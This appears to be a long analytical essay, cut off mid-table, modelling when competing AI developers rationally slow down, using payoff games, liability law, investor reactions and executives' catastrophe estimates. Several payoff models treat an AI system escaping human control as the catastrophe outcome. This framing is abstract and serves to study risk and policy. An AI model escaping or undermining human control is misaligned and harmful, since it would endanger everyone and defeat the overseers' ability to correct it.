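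The reaction is therefore reasonable evidence that investors did not see this delay as a serious threat. It is weak evidence that they welcomed it, and even weaker evidence of how they would react to a longer one. Many may have thought, like Lifland, that delaying for six weeks while research continued would change very little.

A fall in share price would also have cost Anthropic less than it might have a month earlier, because Anthropic had just finished selling new shares. A lower price costs a company money mainly when it sells new shares or pays its staff with them. A developer that still needs to raise money would face a larger k from the same announcement.

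### Could caution pay for itself?

Amodei argues that caution has commercial benefits. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. The same sometimes happens with customers and the media. He calls this a "race to the top" and says it works best for the leading company, although a company that isn't leading can still start one.

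Amodei gives no numbers and has an obvious interest in the claim. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz likes the recruiting effect but suspects that some candidates name a safety practice because they want to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would lead other companies to overestimate the practice's appeal. He is also cautious about Amodei's statement that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or a substantial part of its lead, for its mission. He writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

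If the benefit is real, it mainly raises b, the payoff from slowing alone. A reputation for caution attracts staff and customers who can't find the same caution elsewhere, so the benefit is greatest while rivals race and fades once they copy the practice. It is unusually helpful for coordination because raising b directly narrows the lone-slowing gap, but it would have to be large to offset the loss of many customers.

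Caution may also prepare a company for regulation. Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions were growing as the balance of power in Washington was about to shift. If Congress required a waiting period, a developer already used to one would have less to change. Lifland counts this practice as one of the merits of Anthropic's experiment.

These benefits depend on outsiders believing that the slowdown is real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could know that the delay wasn't "safety-washing", and another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle if Anthropic used the delay as cover for racing. The independent evaluators inside the company could help settle such doubts, so they have commercial value as well as safety value.

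The common opposing argument, that a company pausing alone falls behind without making anyone safer, is no better supported by measurements. In a report summarized by Fudan University, it rests on practical reasoning, much like Amodei's case for caution.

### Which numbers would set s and k?

The revenue calculation gives a rough figure for s. If two developers share a market evenly and one permanently loses 12% of its revenue, it loses 6% of the whole market, compared with the 10% in the worked example. If its revenue path moves back by only three days, the loss is about half a percent of the market. So s could plausibly vary by a factor of more than ten, depending on whether a delay in training becomes an equal delay in sales.

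k is hard to measure from share prices because they are noisy. The worked example's penalty was 8% of a developer's payoff from joint slowing. Anthropic's shares moved by more than that on two trading days in a row, so a penalty of that size could easily go unnoticed in the response to a single announcement. A share price also reflects both lost customers and higher financing costs. Lost customers are already in s, so treating the whole fall as k would count them twice.

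| | Evidence so far | Figure still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Market share lost (s) | 80% of revenue depends on usage; contracts in hand cover less than two months of sales; growth slowed to 45% in a weak quarter | Spending by the same customers with each supplier, before and after a known delay |
| Share of the loss that goes to the rival | OpenAI did better than Anthropic in the third quarter | Where departing customers went, including to open-weight models |
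| Investor penalty (k) | $30 billion of funding that Google can tie to revenue targets; $42 billion of notes at 9%; a 15.9% rise on the day of the announcement | The change in the cost of capital when expected sales stay the same |
| Gain from caution | Amodei's account of recruiting | Hiring and sales that a company won because it slowed |

Customers who buy from several developers at once would be the best source for the first two rows, because their monthly bills would show how quickly they move work between models. A developer could use these bills to estimate its own s before deciding to slow, though it would still have to guess its rival's.

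Even good figures from 2026 would mostly describe delays of a few weeks, and multiplying them would not give the cost of a longer slowdown. Customers who will wait six weeks for a better model may not wait a year. Investor support probably falls unevenly too, declining little while a company can meet its commitments from cash and sharply once it has to raise more money.

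## Does a worse catastrophe make slowing rational sooner?

Lost customers and nervous investors push a developer towards racing. In the worked example, only the private catastrophe loss, K, pushes the other way. With K at its invented value of 500, the developers switch to slowing at an acceleration level of 5.8. They switch at 3.4 if K is 1,000, and at 10.6 if K is 250. So a worse catastrophe can make slowing rational much sooner, but only if it is worse for the developer making the choice and that developer's choice changes the chance of it.

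### The danger a developer adds

The developers switch when xK = 2sV + k, where x is the danger that joint racing adds. With the base numbers the right side is 240, and x rises by ten percentage points per unit of acceleration, so the threshold is

θ* = 1 + 2,400/K.

| Private catastrophe loss K | Danger from joint racing at the switch | Switching threshold θ* |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 96% | 10.6 |
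| 500 | 48% | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 24% | 3.4 |
| 2,000 | 12% | 2.2 |

Each doubling of K halves the distance between the threshold and θ = 1, where AI doesn't speed up research at all.

A developer at the threshold, though, weighs only the danger that its own racing adds. That is 0.6x if its rival slows and the other 0.4x if its rival races, which averages x/2 at even odds. At θ = 5.8, its racing therefore adds an average of 24 percentage points of danger, for an expected loss of 24% of 500, or 120. This equals the average gain from racing in market share and investor support.

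Danger from other sources still doesn't affect the choice. A developer could therefore believe that a catastrophe is likely and would be terrible, yet have no reason to slow down if it thought its own behaviour hardly affected the odds.

For the same reason, the severity of a catastrophe deters racing less when there are more developers. With four developers, a developer at the threshold considers it equally likely that none, one, two or three of the others will race. The danger it would add by racing sums to x across these cases, so the average is x/4. If racing were still worth 120 to it on average, the four would switch to slowing only when joint racing carried a 96% chance of catastrophe. Going from two developers to four has the same effect here as halving K.

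### A firm cannot lose more than it owns

A company's own losses are limited, however great the harm to everyone else. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyses people and firms that can cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates a $100,000 liability the same as one that creates a $30,000 liability. An electricity company with only $100 million to lose might therefore build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

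In the worked example, each developer is worth 500 if both slow. A developer that counted society's entire loss from a catastrophe would slow at 3.4 if that loss were 1,000, and at about 1.2 if it were 10,000. A developer that can lose only 500 slows at 5.8 in both cases.

Anthropic's share sale valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Shareholders could lose all of that, but a catastrophe that cost the world ten times as much would be no worse for them. Most of the company's value would probably vanish in the same event, leaving little to compensate victims.

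Treating K as a fixed sum also ignores what the firm has at the time. A developer that has just taken its rival's customers has more to lose than one that has just lost its own. If a catastrophe destroys whatever the firm then has, the chance of survival multiplies each payoff:

a = 500, b = 360(1 − 0.6x), c = 600(1 − 0.6x), d = 500(1 − x).

The lone-slowing gap is now 240(1 − 0.6x). It shrinks as danger rises, because a firm destroyed by the catastrophe gains nothing from extra customers. Slowing becomes risk-dominant once 500x exceeds the gap, at x = 37%, or an acceleration threshold of about 4.7. This is roughly one unit earlier than with a fixed loss. With these numbers, financial losses alone cannot lower the threshold further, because the catastrophe already takes everything the firm has.

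Shavell shows that the form of liability matters when a firm can't pay in full. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care. For example, suppose a developer with assets of 500 could spend 40 on safety work that cuts the chance of an accident from 10% to 4%. The accident would cost society 5,000, so the work would prevent 300 of expected harm, far more than it costs. Under strict liability, the work would save the developer only 6% of 500, or 30, so the developer would skip it. Under a negligence rule, the work would remove the developer's liability, saving it 10% of 500, or 50, so the developer would do it. But a negligence rule works only if courts can tell how much safety work is enough, and frontier AI changes faster than legal standards usually do.

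Compulsory insurance would make a developer pay for expected harm through its premiums, even if it could never cover the harm when it happened. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve firms' efforts to reduce risk when insurers can see how careful a firm is, and to weaken those efforts when insurers can't. Evaluators inside the AI companies might therefore be useful to insurers too.

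The other requirement in that title, a minimum level of assets, can shut out firms that should operate. Shavell's earlier paper gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but has an expected cost of only about $100,000. Requiring operators to own $2 million in assets excludes some who would pay the $100,000. In AI, such a rule would favour the largest companies, which was Sacks's complaint about Amodei's plan.

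Shavell also considers making other parties liable, such as a parent company or shareholders. This works to the extent that they have their own assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. Google DeepMind has such a parent. Anthropic's outside investors have a lot of money but little formal control. Criminal penalties work differently, because a manager can fear prison even when the firm has no assets left to lose.

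### What do executives count as their own loss?

Managers are also likely to care about staying alive. An executive who expects to die with everyone else in a catastrophe may see that as a far larger loss than the company's value. Altman has no direct equity in OpenAI, according to *Altman深度访谈*, 赵's Chinese report on his October interview with Vanity Fair. If he fears a catastrophe, a fall in the company's value can hardly be his main reason. He also said in the interview that OpenAI's mission would come first if it conflicted with shareholders' interests.

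Several people who run or advise AI companies have estimated how likely disaster is. Scribner (2026) collected some of these estimates in September in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, including older ones from Musk and Amodei. Altman's is from the October interview, and the Anthropic researcher's is from CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

| Who | Stated chance | Of what |
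|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome |
| Elon Musk, xAI | About 20% | "Doom" |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "Non-zero" | The end of civilization |
| Anthropic's head of alignment science | More than 10% | AI killing all humans within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | "Doom" |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | Much less likely than nuclear holocaust | "Doom" |

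Hassabis has criticized such numbers but called the risk probably non-negligible.

Suppose Amodei's range described x, the danger that joint racing adds. In the worked example, slowing is risk-dominant at x = 25% if K is at least 960, and at x = 10% if K is at least 2,400. These thresholds are between two and five times what the company is worth when both developers slow. Anyone who gives real weight to billions of lives, or even a great deal to their own, should easily have a K that large. On these numbers, an executive who believed the estimate and counted the loss in full would not race.

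However, the estimates cover AI from every source, including developers that would carry on regardless, so they are not estimates of x. If half of a 20% risk would remain after both developers slowed, x would be 10%. "Doom" is also vague. Scribner notes that some people mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a risk catastrophic if it could kill at least 100 million people or do something comparably bad, which is a much lower threshold than extinction.

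The numbers are also guesses. When Hinton gave his own, he told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that the figures sound scientific but have no data behind them. Shendruk also misstates the Anthropic researcher's timeframe as "by 2030", when the researcher wrote "within the next decade".

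Public statements might understate what executives believe. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that many executives and senior researchers moderate their language in the press but express the same fear he does, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026) reports that in July Altman declined to put a number on the risk of extinction and said AI probably wouldn't kill everyone. Others suspect that executives exaggerate the risk. Altman conceded in October that some people use extinction risk as an excuse to concentrate power, but he insisted that the risk is real.

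Counting one's own life doesn't always favour caution. Someone who expects advanced AI to cure ageing may see fast progress as their best chance of a very long life. In the worked example, reducing that chance by slowing down would count as a delay cost, which raises the threshold.

### How the fear of losing moves the threshold

Much of the case for racing concerns who controls the result, which market shares describe poorly. An argument made online in August 2026 instead uses three outcomes, measured against a world in which nobody builds superintelligent AI. A developer gets W if it wins the race safely, L if its rival does, and D if the winner's system escapes human control. D is large and negative, and q is the probability of that disaster once somebody has won. A developer that races alone always wins, and if both race, each has an even chance. Slowing means not building the system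 at all.

| This developer's payoff | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **It slows** | 0 | (1 − q)L + qD |
| **It races** | (1 − q)W + qD | (1 − q)(W + L)/2 + qD |

Joint slowing is an equilibrium when racing against a slowing rival is worth no more than 0. This requires q|D| ≥ (1 − q)W, where |D| is the size of the loss, so joint slowing becomes an equilibrium at

q = W/(W + |D|).

If doom is as bad as winning is good, q has to reach 50%. If doom is nine times as bad, 10% is enough, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough.

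L doesn't appear in this formula, because a developer whose rival has stopped can't lose the race. So in this model, making a rival's victory worse can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, even though people who call the race a prisoner's dilemma often point to how terrible that victory would be.

It can still keep both developers racing, because the fear of losing returns as soon as a developer is unsure of its rival. At even odds, slowing is the better choice when the payoffs in the top row of the table add up to more than those in the bottom row:

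(1 − q)L + qD > (1 − q)W + qD + (1 − q)(W + L)/2 + qD.

One qD cancels from each side. Moving the other across and collecting the terms in 1 − q gives

q|D| > (1 − q)(3W − L)/2.

The right side can be rewritten as (1 − q)[W + (W − L)/2]. The first W also appears in the condition for an equilibrium. The extra term, half the difference between winning and losing, comes from uncertainty about the rival.

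The next table assumes that doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. Its last column gives the probability that a developer must assign to its rival slowing when q is 15%.

| Value of losing, L | Joint slowing is an equilibrium from | Slowing is risk-dominant above | Required probability at q = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| W (no preference about who wins) | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 0 | 10% | 14.3% | 46% |
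| −W | 10% | 18.2% | 63% |
| −3W | 10% | 25% | 77% |

In the first row, the developer would be just as happy for its rival to win, so it risks nothing by slowing. Rivals are closer to that row when they expect each other to use the technology in roughly the same way. Two American companies may be closer to it than the United States and China are, although the founders of some American companies distrust one another a good deal.

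Amodei's range of 10% to 25% happens to span the table from top to bottom. If his estimate could stand in for q, what he thinks of his rivals would matter about as much as how dangerous he thinks AI is. These figures come only from the even-odds test. The argument from private signals doesn't apply directly to this model, because slowing alone is never the better choice in it while q is below 100%.

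### Why a shared loss can drop out

David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* presents a model in which the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on when players deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI).

For example, suppose AGI is worth 200 to the first player to deploy it and nothing to the other. Deploying costs 100 and is safe with a probability of 80%. If deployment causes a catastrophe, each player loses 500. The leader's expected payoff is 0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 500 − 100 = −40, and the follower's is −0.2 × 500 = −100. Leading has a negative expected payoff, but following is worse by 60, so each player tries to be first. If each player would lose 5,000 in a catastrophe instead, the leader's expected payoff is −940 and the follower's is −1,000, so the difference is still 60.

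Players in this example race whenever AGI is worth more than 125, however large the loss from a catastrophe. A player with no rival would wait until AGI was worth 250, where deployment breaks even on average. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". Doubling the catastrophe loss to 1,000 raises the upper end to 375 and leaves the lower end at 125, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which players deploy at an expected loss.

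The algebra is right, but it compares leading only with following, and a follower's rival has by definition deployed. In the terms used here, that comparison is the lone-slowing gap, c − b. The catastrophe loss also dropped out of this gap in the worked example, but it stayed in the other half of the condition, the gain from joint slowing. Tan's comparison leaves out this gain because it never includes both players holding back.

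Adding that option to the illustration makes severity matter again. Suppose each player gets 0 if neither deploys, and each is equally likely to be first if both race, so that racing together is worth −70, the average of −40 and −100. The game is now a stag hunt. If the other player is equally likely to slow or race, slowing is worth −50 and racing −55, so slowing is narrowly risk-dominant. If each player loses 300 in a catastrophe instead of 500, racing is risk-dominant. Slowing becomes risk-dominant when the loss exceeds 450.

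Tan contrasts his result with a RAND Corporation model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, in which players choose before the race begins and cooperation can be stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the first mover's gain. He writes that his own model describes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. The models therefore differ on whether a rival might still stop. OpenAI shelved a model in September 2026 and Anthropic delayed one in November, so ruling out a rival's restraint seems too strong, at least for delays of a few weeks.

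A worse catastrophe can even encourage racing if each player thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose each believes that its own system would have an 80% chance of being safe, but its rival's only 70%. With a catastrophe loss of 500, leading is still worth −40, but following is now worth −150, so the advantage of leading grows from 60 to 110. With a loss of 1,000, the advantage is 160. Tan calls the extra advantage a "saviour premium", and the idea closely matches Anthropic's argument that pausing alone would leave the least careful companies in front. He predicts that a limited AI disaster would speed up a race between players who think this way, because it would make them take catastrophe more seriously.

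In the worked example, the same belief only weakens the effect of K. If each developer thinks that its rival racing alone would add 0.7x to the danger instead of 0.6x, the threshold rises from 5.8 to 6.3, but a larger K still lowers it. If a disaster made both developers fear catastrophe more, they would slow sooner, provided it didn't also destroy what trust they had in each other.

Cancellation also requires the loss to fall equally on leader and follower, but some losses wouldn't. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include preventive war among the dangers of racing, since a state might attack to stop an adversary from reaching AGI first. That danger is greatest for whoever is about to win, so it gives the leader a reason to hold back that the follower doesn't share.

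Liability can be designed to do the same. Tan proposes a charge that only the player who deploys an unsafe system would pay. In the illustration, a liability of 1,000 raises the value at which players race from 125 to 375, which is also where deployment starts to benefit the two players taken together. The liability has to be twice each player's loss because the shared loss cancels out, so the charge must account for the harm to both. Tan's calculation leaves out harm to everyone else, so the socially right amount would be higher still.

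In the worked example, raising K by 100 lowers the threshold from 5.8 to 5.0. Imposing a liability of 100 on each developer that raced lowers it to 4.6, because this makes racing alone less attractive without making slowing alone any worse. If two racing developers split the liability instead, the threshold is 4.9, only slightly lower than when K is raised. How a law divides liability could therefore matter nearly as much as the amount.

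A firm destroyed by a catastrophe can't pay any of this. Tan proposes collecting the money first, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. A developer that deployed without independent safety certification would forfeit the deposit whether or not anything went wrong. This is a stronger deterrent than the one in his equations, where the developer pays only if the system fails. With a 20% chance of failure, a certain loss of 200 deters as much as a liability of 1,000.

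Tan concedes that nobody could post a deposit equal to twice the cost of global ruin. He expects liability to work best for disasters that people would survive, and thinks even a partial deposit would help. A developer that expected total dominance might still be willing to pay the deposit, so he would also have the winner share the prize. In the illustration, guaranteeing the follower a third of AGI's value raises the racing point to 375, as full liability does.

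## Is there an acceleration level at which slowing alone pays?

With the worked example's base numbers, a developer does better by slowing when θ is above 8.0, even if its rival keeps racing. Two developers that switch to slowing at 5.8 may never reach that level, but their threshold still depends on it, because the elimination argument works inwards from both ends of the acceleration scale. The argument needs some level, however high, at which slowing alone is the better choice. Rising danger does not guarantee that such a level exists.

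### When one racer brings the whole danger

A developer that slows while its rival races loses 140 in market value and investor support. In return it removes only the danger that its own racing would have added, which is (1 − f)x, where f is the fraction of the danger that comes from the first racer. Slowing alone therefore pays when

(1 − f)xK > sV + k.

If f is 1, the left side is zero at every acceleration level. One racer is then as dangerous as two, so the developer that slows loses 140 without reducing the risk. Even at θ = 11, where catastrophe is certain if anyone races, a developer facing a racer gets 0 from racing and −140 from slowing.

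In the example, there is no upper edge once f is above 0.72, because x can't exceed 100%.

| Share of danger from the first racer, f | Joint slowing is an equilibrium from | Even-odds threshold θ* | Slowing alone pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| 0.6 | 4.33 | 5.8 | 8.0 |
| 0.7 | 3.86 | 5.8 | 10.33 |
| 0.8 | 3.5 | 5.8 | Never |
| 1 | 3.0 | 5.8 | Never |

Whether f is close to 1 depends on what people fear. If the danger is that somebody builds an uncontrollable system, and one racer is as likely to build it as two, f is 1. It is lower if two projects mean two chances of an accident, or if a lone racer with a comfortable lead would take more care than one with a close competitor.

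*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the source of the win, lose and doom payoffs used earlier, assumes that the first superintelligent system can stop any later one. A second builder therefore affects who wins but not the probability of doom, q. Slowing while a rival builds lowers a developer's expected payoff by (1 − q)(W − L)/2, so slowing alone is worse than building in that model whenever q is below 1.

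### What survives without an upper edge

The two bounds in Morris and Shin's elimination argument move independently, so removing the upper edge stops the upper bound from moving but doesn't affect the lower one.

Suppose that f is 1, that the developers' errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, and that each developer takes its own signal as the acceleration level. Racing is dominant below 3. A developer with a signal of 3.5 would gain 25 by slowing if its rival slowed too. But even if the rival slows at every signal above 3, there is a 24% chance that the rival's signal is below 3 and the developer would lose 140 by slowing, so it races. Repeating this reasoning raises the signal below which a developer races from 3 to 3.6, then to 4.1, 4.4 and 4.6, and eventually to 5.8.

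If a developer is sure that its rival will never slow, its best reply is never to slow either, whatever its signal, so there is no starting point for deriving the upper bound. Both developers racing at every acceleration level is therefore an equilibrium, as is both switching from racing to slowing at 5.8. Morris and Shin point out that games like this have a largest and a smallest equilibrium, which here are these two. Any other equilibrium lies between them, so the developers race below 5.8 in every equilibrium.

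If there is no acceleration level at which slowing alone pays, θ* is the lowest level at which developers can be expected to slow. Neither the payoffs nor the private signals ensure that they will slow at θ* or at any higher level.

The equilibrium in which nobody slows becomes more fragile as acceleration rises. With f at 1 and θ at 5.8, a developer needs to be 50% sure that its rival will slow before slowing pays. That falls to 36% at θ = 8 and 26% at θ = 11. If K is 5,000 instead of 500, 6% is enough at θ = 5.8. Two developers that fear catastrophe that much would keep racing only if each were almost certain that the other would. But the required probability never reaches zero, so racing remains an equilibrium.

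Political scientists have studied the same problem in revolutions. *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) models an uprising that succeeds only if enough people join. Each person privately knows how hostile they are to the government and uses that to estimate how hostile everyone else is. Even with this private information, the model has more than one equilibrium, because even the angriest citizen would stay home if nobody else were going to join. In one of these equilibria, a revolution never happens.

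Conditions such as the strength of the regime affect how many people join in the equilibrium where revolution is possible, but not in the one where it is impossible. If developers were in the equivalent of the equilibrium without revolution, a smaller lone-slowing gap would lower the calculated θ* without changing their behavior, unless it also created an acceleration level at which a developer would do better by slowing alone. An observer who saw no change in behavior might wrongly conclude that the gap doesn't matter.

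In Bueno de Mesquita's model, a revolutionary vanguard can use violence to show how much support it has, but it makes the effort mainly in societies where people are already prepared to join. Vanguards and uprisings therefore appear together even if vanguards cause few uprisings. Similarly, if other companies slowed after one AI developer made a sacrifice, it could be hard to tell whether the sacrifice persuaded them or the developer made it because it already expected them to follow.

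The cutoff equilibrium can disappear too. Shadmehr and Bernhardt, in *Monotone and Bounded Interval Equilibria in a Coordination Game with Information Aggregation*, use the example of two officers considering a coup. It succeeds only if both act, and an officer who acts alone is punished however attractive a successful coup would have been. There is always an equilibrium in which neither officer ever acts. The cutoff equilibrium, in which each officer acts on a sufficiently encouraging signal, exists only if the penalty for acting alone is below a certain limit.

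In the worked example with f at 1, the limit is 500. The gain from joint slowing, xK, can't exceed that, so nobody ever slows if the lone-slowing gap is wider. Shadmehr and Bernhardt give a further reason for the limit. Their officers know roughly which values are likely before they get any signal, so an officer who gets an extremely encouraging signal suspects that it is partly error and expects the other's signal to be lower. Raising the cutoff therefore makes each officer less confident that the other will act, and if the penalty is large enough, no cutoff is high enough. Similarly, a developer that got an unprecedented reading of acceleration might believe it but doubt that its rival had seen anything like it.

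They also find equilibria in which players act on moderately high signals but not on the highest ones. Each player fears acting alone on the highest signals, and the fear is correct because the others hold back for the same reason. These equilibria exist only under particular conditions, including prior beliefs that already favour acting together. But without a level of acceleration at which slowing alone is worthwhile, more acceleration need not lead to more restraint.

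### Where an upper edge could come from

Suppose, as an illustration, that two racers each have an independent probability p of causing a catastrophe. The probability of a catastrophe is then p with one racer and 2p − p² with two, so the second racer adds p(1 − p). This increase is largest when p is one half, where it is 25 percentage points. With K at 500, a developer that slows alone gains at most 125 from the lower risk. It loses 140 by slowing, so slowing alone leaves it worse off whatever the value of p.

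If K is 1,000, slowing alone is worthwhile when p is between about 17% and 83%. Above 83%, the rival will probably cause the catastrophe anyway, so the developer has little left to save. The region where slowing alone is worthwhile is therefore a band rather than the upper end of the range. Elimination can still start from this band if it is wide compared with the developers' errors. It can then spread in both directions, because a developer just outside the band thinks its rival may well be inside it.

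In a comment on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, its author notes that slowing alone can also become worthwhile if the loser's system can cause doom. Let h be the probability that it does so after the winner's system has proved safe. If winning is worth 1, losing −1 and doom −9, then once h exceeds one ninth, a developer whose rival builds does better to pause, because a certain loss is better than an even chance of winning with that additional risk.

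A penalty that falls only on racers can make slowing alone the better choice even when f is 1. With a liability of 200 for each developer that raced before a catastrophe, slowing alone is better than racing above θ = 8. A law could have the same effect before any catastrophe occurs. Suppose it made racing unprofitable above θ = 10 and had no effect below that. If the developers' errors were tiny and both were sure that the law would apply, elimination would start at 10 and work down until both were certain to slow above 5.8, even if acceleration never reached 10.

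That relies heavily on a distant rule. Developers who don't reason through many rounds might ignore it until they were close to 10. A rule that takes effect near θ* would require much less of this reasoning.

### When firms can see each other slow down

A developer may also gain from slowing alone because doing so is temporary, ending when the rival responds or the developer starts racing again. Fudenberg and Koh allow for both in a model of two firms that can change speed at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Each firm's capability is the total of its past progress. Safety work advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only while the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety work can support, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where β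 is smaller than α.

The comparison is between two strategies, racing and pacing. A firm that follows the racing strategy always races. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader waits for it if waiting is worthwhile. Once the two firms are level and have advanced exactly as far as safety work supports, they move forward together at speed g.

The result depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster at which racing would have the same value as it actually has for firms that start level with safety.

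| Effective hazard | Is it an equilibrium for both to follow the racing strategy? | Is it an equilibrium for both to follow the pacing strategy? |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Yes | No |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − g)α | No | Yes |

The cutoffs are easiest to understand when the hazard is constant. If both firms race instead of pacing, each gains 1 − g in speed. Each unit of that gain raises a firm's profit growth by α − β, because its rival's progress offsets part of the benefit of its own. Racing together is worthwhile only if the extra growth, (1 − g)(α − β), exceeds the hazard.

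If a leader's rival will race whatever happens, the rival's progress hurts the leader equally whether the leader races or paces, so β does not affect the choice. By pacing, the leader gives up growth of (1 − g)α and avoids the hazard. If the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, the leader gains more from even a short spell of pacing before it resumes the race than it loses by letting the rival narrow the gap. The spell is safe because a rival that is still behind adds no danger of its own.

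In this model, there is an acceleration level at which slowing alone benefits a firm, but only if that firm is ahead. When two firms are tied, one firm racing creates as much danger as both racing, because the racer alone sets the frontier (the case f = 1). A firm that expects its rival to race regardless therefore can't make itself safer by slowing. If firms can hide new capabilities before deploying them, both firms racing from a tied start remains a Nash equilibrium outcome, however short the delay and however high the hazard.

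Firms that observe each other immediately are in a better position. If two firms are tied and one pauses, the other takes the lead, and the new leader's fear of disaster partly protects the firm that paused. Fudenberg and Koh use this to show that each firm is guaranteed a minimum payoff. The guarantee holds only if firms discount the future at a rate above α and safety work moves at more than half of racing speed.

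Between the two cutoffs, the value of slowing first depends on what the rival does later. In the earlier example of a leader that would lose about 1.5% by letting a determined racer catch up, α is 2, β is 1, g is one half and the discount rate is 3. The cutoffs are therefore 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard of 0.9 lies between them. Slowing first is worth 0.3396 per unit of the leader's initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing immediately.

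The same formula gives about 0.370 if the rival starts pacing as soon as it has caught up. By slowing first, the leader loses about 0.005 if the rival keeps racing and gains 0.025 if the rival joins in, so it should slow first if it thinks the rival has at least a 17% chance of joining. In the single-choice example at θ*, a developer needs that chance to be 50%. The possible loss is small here because the leader sees at once whether the rival joins and can go back to racing if it doesn't.

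Fiercer competition (a higher β) extends this middle range downwards, because β appears only in the lower cutoff. If β rises from 1 to 1.5 in the example, the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the upper cutoff stays at 1.

Faster safety work lowers both cutoffs, which makes pacing easier to sustain and racing harder. If g were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would be 0.2 and 0.4.

A developer that puts off slowing until the danger is extreme might also find that a pause is no longer worthwhile. Capability that already exceeds what safety work supports stays dangerous during a pause, and the further ahead it is, the longer the pause has to last. Under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, firms that have gone too far ahead of safety keep racing, because the wait would mean too much lost growth and too much exposure to disaster.

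Between the cutoffs, both firms would prefer that they both pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down if the other plans to race. Private signals might select one of the two equilibria, as in a global game, but the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model observe everything, except that in one version they do not observe each other's undeployed capabilities.

### When does a front-runner gain by pausing alone?

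The advantage of being ahead also appears in Roussel and colleagues' model of states racing to superintelligence, where the safety of the result depends on which state wins. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control, while a winner that paused never does. Pausing makes a state less likely to win. In the main case, two equally capable states each have a 50% chance of winning if both race, but a state that pauses alone has an 18% chance.

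Let C be the harm from a loss of control, measured against a safe win worth 1. Against a rival that races, a front-runner pauses if

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × P − 1.

Here s is the 85% chance that a racing winner keeps control, W is the winner's advantage (1 if the winner takes everything), and P is the front-runner's chance of losing when both make the same choice. B measures how much a state gains in the contest by racing. It equals (1 − s)/σ, where σ is the uncertainty about who will win.

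The table applies their formulas with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. The lead is in the model's units of capability. "Any" means that the state would pause even if a loss of control did no harm beyond removing the benefit of winning.

| Front-runner's lead | Front-runner pauses alone if C is at least | Laggard pauses alone if C is at least | Laggard joins a pause if C is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 1.6 |
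| 0.1 | 4.3 | 13.4 | 2.8 |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 16.4 | 3.6 |
| 0.3 | Any | 17.8 | 3.9 |

A lead helps because a front-runner that pauses may still win, in which case nothing goes wrong. In the terms of the worked example, f is about 0.82 between equals. It is 0.38 for a front-runner with a lead of 0.2, so pausing alone removes more than 60% of the danger.

Only one of the two states has to be willing to pause alone. With a lead of 0.2 and C at 5, the front-runner pauses whatever its rival does. The laggard would not pause alone, but it prefers to join a pause, so the only equilibrium is for both to pause. The elimination argument could also start this way for unequal AI developers, from an acceleration level at which just one of them would slow alone, if the other would then follow.

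If C is only 2, the front-runner still pauses but the laggard races, hoping to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". The pause is worthwhile for the front-runner, but it doesn't get the laggard to pause too and may even encourage it to race.

Uncertainty about the race lowers the C at which a state would pause alone. With σ at 0.2, equal states would do so from a C of about 2.2 instead of 8.9, because racing improves their chances of winning less. The model has important limits. Each state chooses only once, and a racing winner's 15% risk stays the same however fast AI research becomes, so faster research raises the perceived harm but not its probability. The race also ends when one state wins, although in reality a loser might go on to build a dangerous system of its own.

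### How long can a leader stay ahead while it pauses?

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, estimates how long a leader can pause before losing its head start. Two countries go through the takeoff, and the follower begins six months behind. It advances through its own research and by copying the leader's discoveries, and copying supplies 81% of its progress at first. If the leader stops, there is less and less left to copy, so the follower takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. The leader can therefore pause for at most 12 months without being overtaken.

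The leader continues its safety research during the pause. Gan compares the resulting probability of catastrophe with the probability under other policies, assuming in each case that the follower races.

| Leader's policy | Total risk | Part from the leader's AI | Part from the follower's AI | Total risk if the follower carries on after the leader finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
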